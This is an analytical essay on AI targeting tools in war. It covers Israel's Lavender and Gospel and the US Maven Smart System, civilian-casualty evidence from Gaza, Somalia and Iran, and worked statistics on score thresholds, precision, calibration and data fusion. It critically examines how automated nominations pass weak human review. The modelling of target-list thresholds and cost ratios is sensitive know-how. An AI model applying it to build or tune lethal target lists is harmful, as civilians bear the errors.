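A soldier later described a similar method to the Washington Post. His unit estimated civilian casualties for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. They counted the phones connected to a nearby tower and divided that number by the number of people thought to live in the district. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The formula left out children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. If his account is accurate, the commander decided on each building separately, as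 the IDF says, but relied on a crude estimate.

For Lavender, Human Rights Watch relied largely on the Unit 8200 lecture, which it believes describes either Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. The lecturer's method was positive unlabelled learning. Developers label some people as members of armed groups, and the algorithm searches the unlabelled people for those who resemble them. The algorithm has no confirmed set of civilians for comparison. Human Rights Watch considers this an inadequate way to identify lawful targets, because the resulting criteria have no basis in humanitarian law and outsiders cannot examine them.

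The organisation confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does. It could not document when or where the military used any of the four tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. The study is therefore good evidence about the tools' data and design, but it adds little to the press reports on how reviewers behaved.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, repeats the organisation's findings and calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It also calls on states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". That September, the German news site Netzpolitik published *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about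 an analysis that concludes Lavender violates humanitarian law.

According to Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026), 24 Israeli intelligence personnel speak in the documentary *NAZA* about automated targeting and civilian deaths that the army authorised in advance. The Lavender investigation had six witnesses, some of whom may be among the 24. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has demanded criminal indictments.

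### "Autonomous in all but name"

Critics have taken this record to show that the systems were autonomous weapons in everything but name. To fit the definition despite the human approval, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. Software selected the people who came up for approval.
2. The approval could not reveal that the software had selected the wrong person.
3. After the approval, nobody reconsidered whether the person was a fighter.
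4. An approval of this kind does not count as human intervention.

The military's own account partly supports the first premise. The IDF accepts that Gospel suggests which structures analysts should look into, and in November 2023 its spokesperson said Gospel's automatic tools "produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF acknowledges Lavender only as a database. On this point, the Unit 8200 lecture is better evidence than the anonymous testimony, because an officer described the ranking and the threshold in his own words before the war.

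Whether the second premise is true depends almost entirely on the contested testimony. It is false if analysts independently examined every nomination, but true of every man on the list if they only listened for a male voice. Going by the Washington Post's evidence, it was true of some approvals but not others.

The number of targets alone doesn't prove that nobody had time to check them, though the legal scholar Lubin suggests in Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* that it made proper human verification impossible. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target operation around the clock early in the war. If each worked twelve hours a day, and the army struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, that comes to about eight hours of work per target. This estimate is rough because many of those soldiers had other things to do, the army already had files on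 some of the targets, and it also generated targets that it never struck.

The IDF says a commander reviews the intelligence before each strike, which would make the third premise false. The testimony mostly supports the premise. The sources describe later decisions about the bomb, the building and the number of civilians inside, but none of these prompted anyone to check again whether the man belonged to Hamas.

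The fourth premise is that an approval counts only if the person giving it had some grounds for refusing. This seems right, and someone who believes everything the IDF says about its procedures could still accept it.

Even if all four premises hold, "autonomous weapon" is not quite the right description. The software, according to the sources, effectively determined who counted as a fighter. People decided that the lowest-ranking members of Hamas were worth killing at home, and how many of their relatives and neighbours could die with them. Officers also chose whom to track, and they rejected some houses because too many people were inside. Human Rights Watch concludes that the tools are not autonomous weapons but present similar problems, which fits the evidence better. Its surveillance researcher Zach Campbell told +972 Magazine that the technology is problematic, but that people decide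 how the army uses it.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this view, the approvals were useful even if they caught no mistakes, because each strike came with a target and a signature. The testimony shows intense pressure for numbers and very lenient limits, which is consistent with this argument, but it doesn't show that anyone designed the approval step as cover.

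If the IDF is right about what its analysts did, the argument fails because its second premise is false. Software would still have influenced which buildings the analysts examined, and how well they examined them would still matter. In its explanation, the IDF gives no figures for how long analysts spend on a suggestion or how often they reject one.

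## Maven Smart System: faster targeting with fewer staff

The US military has been more open about Maven Smart System, its main targeting software, than Israel has been about Lavender and Gospel. It let outside researchers watch soldiers use the system in an exercise, and several of the people who built it have spoken on the record. Many of them talked to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026. In a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) suspects that Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated account.

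### From drone video to a strike order

Project Maven began because drones in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than trained analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to go through the footage. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The deputy defence secretary approved the project in April 2017, and by the end of that year Cukor's team had sent algorithms to Somalia.

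The special operations troops there thought the software was useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But according to Kraus, more than half of its detections were wrong.

Google, an early partner, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, built the platform that became Maven Smart System. "Maven" now means the whole programme, including the platform and the image-recognition models.

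*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents to describe how the system handles a target. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model finds a possible target in live drone or satellite imagery and draws a yellow box around it. People can check and validate the label. If a user selects the object as a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

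Staff used to do all this on eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

A Maven nomination that comes from imagery is easier to check than a Lavender score, because the reviewer can look at what the yellow box marks in the picture. But the label only identifies the kind of object, so even if the software correctly labels a truck, somebody still has to find out who is driving it.

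### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best public evidence on Maven's speed comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys to crises at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the corps developed the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

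Scarlet Dragon started in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters and now takes place three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War. Participants practise the whole targeting sequence, in which they find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those that would be unlawful to attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. They begin with simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so users could soon try each new version.

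OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers judged the suggestion correct, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), reports that the corps's first experiment with the platform, in August 2020, did not go especially well. This may have been the same test. The corps kept practising, and by 2024 it could complete a "target pass", the digital handover of a target to a firing unit, in under a minute, C4ISRNET reported.

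Probasco's most quoted finding is that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target, which would give a cell of 20 little more than one person-minute for each decision.

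It is hard to know exactly what the comparison measures. The study doesn't define "performance" or give an error rate for either cell. Probasco studied how the army managed to build the software, and she deliberately left out operational details. Later accounts also disagree about the date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the achievement in 2022, while CSIS attributes it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. The figure of 20 also appears to leave out the engineers from at least 21 companies who built and adjusted the software, some of whom sat beside the soldiers during exercises.

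Still, a large saving is plausible, because the older process involved a lot of copying and collecting. Cukor told an interviewer in March 2026 that before these tools, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is right, software could remove most of the work without affecting anyone's judgement. This is probably the best argument that faster targeting need not be more careless.

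The two sets of numbers don't quite fit together, though. If 2,000 people spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people can do at most a third of that, even if the software collects all the data. Cukor was speaking loosely and not about the 2003 cell in particular, so the calculation proves little about that cell. But it suggests that a hundredfold cut in staff would mean either that less analysis is done or that the software now does some of it.

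In the exercises, intelligence analysts still reviewed the images the software highlighted, decision-makers chose the targets, and the chain of command approved each strike request. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the platform sends target information and firing orders to artillery units only after a human approves.

The soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off because their accuracy had dropped. This is good evidence that trained users can disregard the output, an ability Blanchard and Bruun treat as the main safeguard for decision support. But these users had frequent contact with the developers and were not under enemy fire.

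An exercise is a fair test of how long each step takes and how many people it needs. It can also show whether the software recognises a tank on a training range. Because the organisers place the targets and know what they are, it can't show how often the system would list a farmer's truck as a target in a town where few trucks belong to an army. It also can't show whether the staff would notice a family in the house next door. A cell that doubled its speed by checking targets less carefully might get the same results on the range.

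In May 2025, the British Army ran a similar test at an exercise in Estonia. It used ASGARD, a network that connects sensors, AI software and weapons, to see whether it could find and strike targets faster. The same limits apply to any time savings measured there.

### A correct detection at Barisha

Maven contributed to an attack in a real operation before the corps's first exercise. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept with the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it.

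A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he was in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, as it was supposed to, and a test of Maven's accuracy would have counted the detection as a success. The commander mistakenly treated the vehicle as a threat during a raid, when there may have been little time to learn more.

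The detection still mattered, because without it the car might have driven past unnoticed. Software that finds more objects gives people more occasions to decide whether to attack, and some of those decisions will be wrong even if the software makes no mistakes.

### Targeting tempo in Ukraine and Iran

Use of Maven grew quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The 18th Airborne Corps used it to find possible Russian targets and passed them to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a euphemism meant to avoid the impression that the United States was fighting Russia directly. Kraus reports that the corps sent 70 of these on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

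One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is one person's recollection, and rapid agreement is reasonable if the boxes contain obvious tanks, but it is much less deliberate than the sequence soldiers rehearse in Scarlet Dragon. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps at the time, later agreed wholeheartedly with Manson that Maven was a weapons system. If the Pentagon's lawyers agreed too, it would be difficult to argue that Maven is exempt from the legal duty to review new weapons.

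By early 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field) had licences for Maven Smart System. The United States used the system that year in its war against Iran. CSIS says it helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said in an update, cited by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that the total had reached 5,500 by 11 March, the twelfth day. That is an average of roughly 400 a day after the first day.

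The drop is a reason not to treat the first day's figure as the rate at which Maven produces targets. Planners can prepare targets for months before a war and then attack many of them at once. It is not publicly known how many of the first 1,000 targets came from lists that predated the campaign, or how many of those Maven had helped compile.

Comparisons with earlier wars are also confusing. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) calls the first day nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform existed. Since the Iraq attack happened long before Maven, the two statements can't both be true of the number of targets struck in a day.

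The tenfold figure may really describe how fast staff can process targets. CSIS quotes an anonymous official from the US imagery analysis agency, who credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. This roughly agrees with Manson's statement to GZERO Media (2026) that the system's capacity rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day once it included language models such as Anthropic's Claude. These statements from people close to the programme describe capacity, not how many targets Maven nominated in Iran or how many of those were correct.

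*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, gives a larger total, citing Reuters as its source that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The word "supported" leaves unclear who selected the targets. Maven may have nominated them, or staff who already had a target may have used Maven to choose an aircraft or see where friendly forces were.

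Cooper said during the campaign that people would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot", and that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Manson does not dispute that people make the final decisions, but GZERO Media reports that she is concerned the process leading up to the commander's decision now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check it is eroding. Some months after an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing, which Oliverio (2026) covers in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

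### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia was one of the first places where American forces used Maven, so it offers a rare chance to compare civilian harm before and after the software arrived. Airwars has recorded alleged US strikes there since 2007. *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars' version of Shabibi's investigation, says Maven reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017.

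The counts below cover the two years on either side of that date. They come from the investigation, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
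| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

The higher toll per strike is the weaker finding because it rests on small numbers. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, so the difference between the two shares could easily be due to chance.

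It is also unclear how much Maven contributed to any of this. According to The Intercept (2019), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. The designation loosened earlier rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so they applied to part of the earlier period and all of the later one.

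The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Shabibi concedes that this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The troops in Somalia also disconnected the software at first, so Maven may have had no influence on strikes for some of the period after it arrived.

The US military would reject Airwars's counts. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 the military's Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties. Airwars works from public allegations, so it may include some false ones and miss deaths that nobody reported. A constant bias would distort the totals more than the trend, but more intensive reporting after 2017 could make the increase look larger than it was.

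The investigation's headline, that civilian deaths rose when the military implemented AI, is accurate about the order of events but easy to misread as a claim that AI caused the rise. Its more careful conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, seems right for Somalia. The increase in strikes is also what one would expect if Maven found more targets and sped up the targeting cycle, as its designers wanted.

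### The case that Maven protects civilians

Supporters of Maven argue that people make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if opposition at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another member, who had witnessed American forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot, because it would have recognised patterns that the humans missed.

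The general idea is sound, because software that monitors the whole picture continuously might spot a child at its edge, and the person in the bushes shows that Maven could detect things people overlooked. CSIS adds that decision-makers need to know where civilians and friendly forces are, and that the platform shows this information in the same interface as the target. In its reply to Airwars and The Intercept, Palantir called the technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

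Supporters haven't produced measurements to back their claims. The claim about Kabul is a guess about what a model would have detected and how the crew would have responded. CSIS asserts that the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but its evidence is that the interface makes validation quick, which supports only the claim about speed.

The public figures are mostly discouraging, although they concern older models. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine also caused errors, as did tanks with their turrets blown off. By all accounts the software has improved greatly since then. The military has not published comparable results for current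 models, or said how they perform when first used in a new landscape.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are enthusiastic about the technology and cite research on how AI could prevent some common causes of civilian harm, but they think its net effect on that harm will largely depend on how well leaders implement and oversee the systems. One risk they list is that officers who learned to double-check their information will stop because they assume the software already has. Another is that leaders impressed by its speed will allow too few people and too little time for difficult judgements. The army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that it would rather use the hours it saves to get through more targets than to look at each one more carefully.

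## How score thresholds and accepted error rates decide who is listed

Before a reviewer sees a name, someone has decided how closely a person must resemble known fighters for the software to list him. In a scoring system such as Lavender, this threshold is a minimum score. Lowering the threshold slightly can add thousands of people to the list, and most of those added may be civilians.

### From data to a list

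A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, in this case targets and everyone else. It uses features, which are recorded facts about a person, such as how often he changes phones. In training, the program learns how strongly each feature, alone or combined with others, is associated with being a known fighter. It then gives everyone in the population a score, and the system lists everyone who scores above a threshold.

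Most features have no legal significance in themselves. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates the facts that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxies that tend to accompany them. A uniform is also a proxy, and usually an excellent one. When fighters wear no uniform, developers have to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's invented example, 90 per cent of the people who show all ten proxies are targets. Among people who show nine, the figure might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing.

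It isn't clear who chose Lavender's features. Opinio Juris describes people declaring in advance which attributes a Hamas member has. But +972 Magazine attributes a 2021 book on building a "target machine" to the commander of Unit 8200, and that book describes people choosing the first features and the software later finding more by itself. With that method, perhaps nobody can fully explain why a person scored 85.

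### A million people

Suppose a system screens one million people, of whom 3 per cent are real targets. That share is the base rate, b. Let t be the share of real targets that the system catches, and f the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. Precision, the share of listed people who are real targets, is then:

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The fraction is the number of real targets on the list divided by the total number of people on it. The table compares two thresholds using invented numbers.

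| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets caught (t) | 90% | 95% |
| Others wrongly flagged (f) | 1% | 3% |
| Correct listings | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Wrong listings | 9,700 | 29,100 |
| Precision | 74% | 49% |

An f of 1 per cent produces many errors because it applies to 970,000 people. Even with the strict threshold, about one listed person in four is not a target.

The looser threshold adds 20,900 people to the list, and only 1,500 of them are real targets. This means 93 per cent of the added names are wrong, which is worse than the fall from 74 to 49 per cent suggests. An officer who lowers the threshold because the targets have run out, as B. described, gets names from this group.

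### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

If "90 per cent accurate" refers to precision, 10 of every 100 people listed are listed wrongly. It could also mean that the system classifies nine in ten people correctly in each group, so that t is 90 per cent and f is 10 per cent. In the example, that produces 27,000 correct listings and 97,000 wrong ones, a precision of 22 per cent. Or it could mean the share of the whole million that the system classifies correctly. That measure is almost worthless here, because a program that listed nobody would still classify 97 per cent of people correctly.

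In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn that comparing accuracy between samples with different base rates is generally meaningless. Overall guarantees of reliability have a similar problem. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested methods designed to guarantee a fixed level of reliability on 15 datasets, including credit-card fraud and truck failures. They found that a model can meet a 90 per cent target overall while covering fewer than 1 per cent of the rare cases.

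Legal writing can also confuse these terms. Wolf defines the rate of false positives as the share of non-targets that a system wrongly classifies, which is f. He later puts it at 1 in 100 for a group of whom 99 per cent are targets, but this is the share of wrong names on a list. In the strict example, f is 1 per cent and the share of wrong names is 26 per cent.

The Israeli army's reported test of Lavender checked people whom the software had already selected, so its 90 per cent figure estimates precision, the share of selected people who were correctly identified. If the sample was 300 people, the margin of sampling error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. On a list of 37,000 at the same threshold, that would mean roughly 2,500 to 5,000 wrong names. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues more generally that even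 a confirmed low error rate puts thousands of civilians at risk when a system produces targets at this pace.

A sample of a few hundred people can show that a list is mostly right, but not much more. If 20 of the 300 people lived in one district, the margin of error for that district would be about 13 percentage points. The sample contains none of the real targets that the software missed, so it can't show how many there were. The analysts could also easily have repeated the software's mistakes if they checked the sample against the same phone records that the software had used.

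### The cost ratio behind a cut-off

Suppose for now that a score is a true probability, p, that the person is a target. Let C1 be the cost of a wrong listing and C2 the cost of missing a real target. Listing the person has an expected cost of (1 − p)C1, and leaving the person off has an expected cost of pC2. Listing is therefore the cheaper choice when:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

A cut-off of 0.9 implies that a wrong listing is nine times as bad as a missed target. At 0.8 it is four times as bad, and at 0.5 the two mistakes are equally bad. The officer who sets the cut-off also sets this ratio, perhaps without ever having thought about it.

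In the worked example, the looser threshold catches 1,500 more targets but adds 19,400 wrong listings. This is worthwhile only if missing a target is at least 13 times as bad as wrongly listing someone.

The reasoning is standard in medicine and machine learning, and some civilian researchers state their ratio openly. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) covers software that helps decide whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order. In its main results, wrongly keeping a kidney in that order counts as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, which puts the cut-off at two thirds. The paper also tests six other ratios, so readers who disagree with this one can see what difference another would make.

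Medical cut-offs are often low because missing an illness usually does far more harm than a false alarm, which may lead only to another test. A low cut-off for military targets makes sense only if a listing also leads to further checks rather than to an attack.

One intelligence officer who defended the reliance on Lavender told +972 Magazine that verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but verifying a junior militant was not. But if a junior militant matters little, failing to attack him does little harm, so under the formula the cut-off for attacking him should be higher. A shortage of time to check doubtful junior targets is a reason to drop them rather than attack them unchecked.

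Any cut-off below certainty accepts some wrong listings. It is reasonable to object to putting a numerical value on a civilian's life, but leaving the ratio unstated only makes it harder to challenge. The formula is too lenient in one respect, because it assumes that a correct listing causes no harm. If an attack on a real fighter also kills his neighbours, the cut-off has to be higher.

### Calibration and drift

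The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of people who score 0.9 are targets. There is no public evidence that a Lavender score of 90 meant a 90 per cent probability that the person was a target.

*Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) illustrates how far real scores can depart from the formula. The study looked for the cut-off with the lowest total cost at each of three cost ratios. The table compares its results for two datasets with the formula's predictions.

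| Cost of a missed attack relative to a false alarm | Formula | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The best cut-offs fall as misses are given more weight, as expected, but one is more than four times the predicted value, probably because the scores were not calibrated probabilities. Singh and colleagues warn that when scores are overconfident, a cut-off based on the weight given to each kind of mistake no longer guarantees any particular error rate. An outsider who learned that an army used a cut-off of 0.8 therefore couldn't infer how the army weighted mistakes without also knowing how well calibrated the scores were.

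Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. A program that gives everyone in the worked example a score of 3 per cent is perfectly calibrated but can't tell them apart. Flores and colleagues add that a system only needs to be calibrated around the cut-off. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) points out that calibrated scores let users decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error without retraining the model. An army could therefore change how it weighs civilian lives by entering a new number.

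Scores can also be calibrated for the wrong population. Flores and colleagues note that developers often train medical models on a more even mix of sick and healthy people than doctors will see. If half the people in the training data were fighters, a score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent probability that a person is a fighter. In a population where only 3 per cent are fighters, the same evidence gives a probability of about 22 per cent. Developers can correct for this if they know the real base rate, and if fighters and civilians each still look the way they did in the training data. The method described in the Unit 8200 lecture used labelled fighters but no confirmed civilians, so developers can't work out the base rate from the data alone, and someone has to assume one.

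War can change civilians' behaviour in ways that raise their scores. A source told +972 Magazine that in war Palestinians change phones all the time, lose them or give them to friends. Frequent changes of phone were among the features that could raise a score. If such behaviour raised f from 1 to 3 per cent in the worked example while t stayed at 90 per cent, precision would fall from 74 to 48 per cent at the same threshold. Precision would also fall if military success reduced the number of real targets. If half of them died or left and f stayed at 1 per cent, the system would still wrongly list 9,700 people, and precision would fall to 58 per cent.

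Frequent updates can correct this drift, but they can also change the scores, so that earlier tests no longer apply. The head of AI at Unit 8200 said that his unit updated its systems 150 times during the ten-day war of May 2021, The Jerusalem Post reported. He also said that the unit used intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. That works only if officers check the names, because approving them unchecked confirms the software's mistakes.

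### Who sets the threshold

Neither the Unit 8200 lecture nor B.'s account identifies the rank of the person who set or lowered the threshold.

Several writers agree that armed forces shouldn't leave the choice of threshold to whoever is on shift. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point that they must decide in advance how to balance missed threats against civilian harm, and should base that decision on their doctrine, rules of engagement and accountability for the results. Wolf treats the required probability as one of the precautions that a commander must quantify and weigh under the law on verifying targets. RUSI says human involvement is arguably most important in setting the identification threshold, because a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

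If analysts catch most of the mistakes, a threshold only determines how many leads they look into, which is how the IDF describes its tools. Suppose reviewers in the worked example reject 90 per cent of the wrong listings and none of the real targets. The approved list then has a precision of 97 per cent with the strict threshold and still 91 per cent with the looser one. If they reject only 10 per cent of the wrong listings, precision with the looser threshold is 52 per cent, and the threshold has effectively decided who gets attacked.

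A commander can't know whether a threshold is safe without knowing how many mistakes the reviewers catch. Lowering the threshold is likely to produce more mistakes and also make reviewers worse at catching them, since the same reviewers have more names to check.

The weight given to reviewers' time can determine whether anyone gets a proper review. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out a policy for medical decisions with two cut-offs, in which people review only the cases in between. To apply it to targeting, suppose a missed target carries a penalty of 1, a wrong listing 9 and a review 0.5. The policy with the lowest expected penalty leaves out everyone who scores below 0.5, sends those who score up to about 0.94 to a reviewer and lists the rest automatically. If the penalty for a review is 0.9 or more, the software decides every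 case. The calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, so in practice a hurried review is worth even less. The reported approval of junior targets in Gaza came close to leaving every decision to the software.

Changing the definition of a target can have as much effect as moving the threshold, and it can make the system look more accurate. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,700 people wrongly listed under the strict threshold are police officers, and a commander decides to count police as fighters. Precision rises from 74 to 79 per cent, although the list contains the same people.

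When reviewers catch few mistakes, setting the threshold is a targeting decision, and it should require the authority to approve attacks on the scale the threshold allows. Engineers can estimate how many correct and wrong listings each setting will produce, but they have no mandate to choose the setting. If meaningful human control requires information, time and authority, the person who sets the threshold needs all three, and a record of each change would show who made it.

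### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers may see a score without being told the threshold or how often people with that score turn out to be targets. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's model that the commander can't fully audit. The commander hears "confidence point nine four". The article suggests that operators should state the model's identity and the origin of its data along with the score. That would help, but 0.94 is still hard to interpret without test results for people in the same population who scored about 0.94.

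*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) presents a mock-up in which an officer guarding a camp sees the system's confidence and the features that contributed most to its prediction. The system rates "playing" and "running" about equally likely and "digging" somewhat less so. These ratings help the officer recognise that the people outside the camp are children at play, which a single threat score might have concealed.

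### The thresholds that analysts don't state

Human analysts also apply a threshold when they decide that the evidence against a man is good enough, though few could express it as a probability. Rules of engagement require "positive identification", which Viveros Álvarez explains as reasonable certainty, and two analysts can disagree about what is reasonable. An analyst's standard may also shift with fatigue or grief. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

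A stated number is easier to test, record and dispute than an analyst's feeling that a file is strong enough, which is a good reply to anyone who objects to numerical thresholds as such. Santoro goes further and argues that an operator under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, can't reliably correct the system's individual decisions. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to a reviewer who has several hours and a second source of information.

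The comparison with analysts also leaves out how cases reach them. Analysts traditionally opened a file because something had already drawn attention to a person, so real targets were much more common in their files than in the general population. If half the people in those files are real targets, an analyst who catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others produces a list with 90 per cent precision. A program with the same error rates that screens the whole million produces a list with 22 per cent precision. To reach 90 per cent in mass screening, an army needs software that wrongly flags only about 0.3 per cent of civilians, or reviewers who find most of the mistakes.

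## What a reviewer can check in a nomination built from fused data

A reviewer can find a mistake only by comparing the nomination with other information. Often the only information available is a page on a screen that software has assembled from phone records, imagery, intercepted calls and old database entries. This process, called data fusion, saves the reviewer from searching several programs, but it can also remove the details that would show where a nomination is weak.

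### From four records to one file

The file on the man in the town under rocket fire might start with four items. Network records put his phone near a launch site on two evenings. A drone filmed someone loading a van outside his building. An interpreter summarised an intercepted call about a delivery. A database entry from nine years ago lists his address as a house that an armed group used.

Software first converts each item into a standard record so that it can search and compare the items. This can hide uncertainty in the original data. A connection to a phone mast places a phone only within an area that may cover many streets, but the map shows the phone as a dot. The record of a call has room for only one topic, even if the interpreter was unsure whether the caller meant rockets or flour.

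Next, the software works out which records concern the same person, a step engineers call entity resolution. The match is usually probable rather than certain, since the man's brother may have bought the phone and the drone video may not show a face. Once the software has linked the records, the file describes where the man went, although the evidence only concerns where a phone went. Officers in Gaza described mix-ups over phones and names, which enter a file at this step.

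The software then combines the linked records into a score or a summary. Unless someone has programmed it to discount old information, the nine-year-old address may count as much as last night's call. Contrary evidence is especially easy to lose, because a program that searches for signs of militancy may have no field for recording that the man opens a bakery at five every morning.

No one could read all of this material, so somebody has to leave most of it out. The danger is that the reviewer can't recover the omitted details, or doesn't know they existed.

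### One phone counted three times

Fusion can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose one man in 100 in the town belongs to a launch crew, so the odds for any particular man are 1 to 99. An indicator that is ten times as common among crew members as among other men multiplies those odds by ten. With three such indicators, the calculation is:

1:99 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000:99

That is a probability of 91 per cent. But the multiplication is valid only if the indicators are independent within each group. A crew member who shows one indicator must be no more likely than other crew members to show the others, and the same must hold among people who are not crew members.

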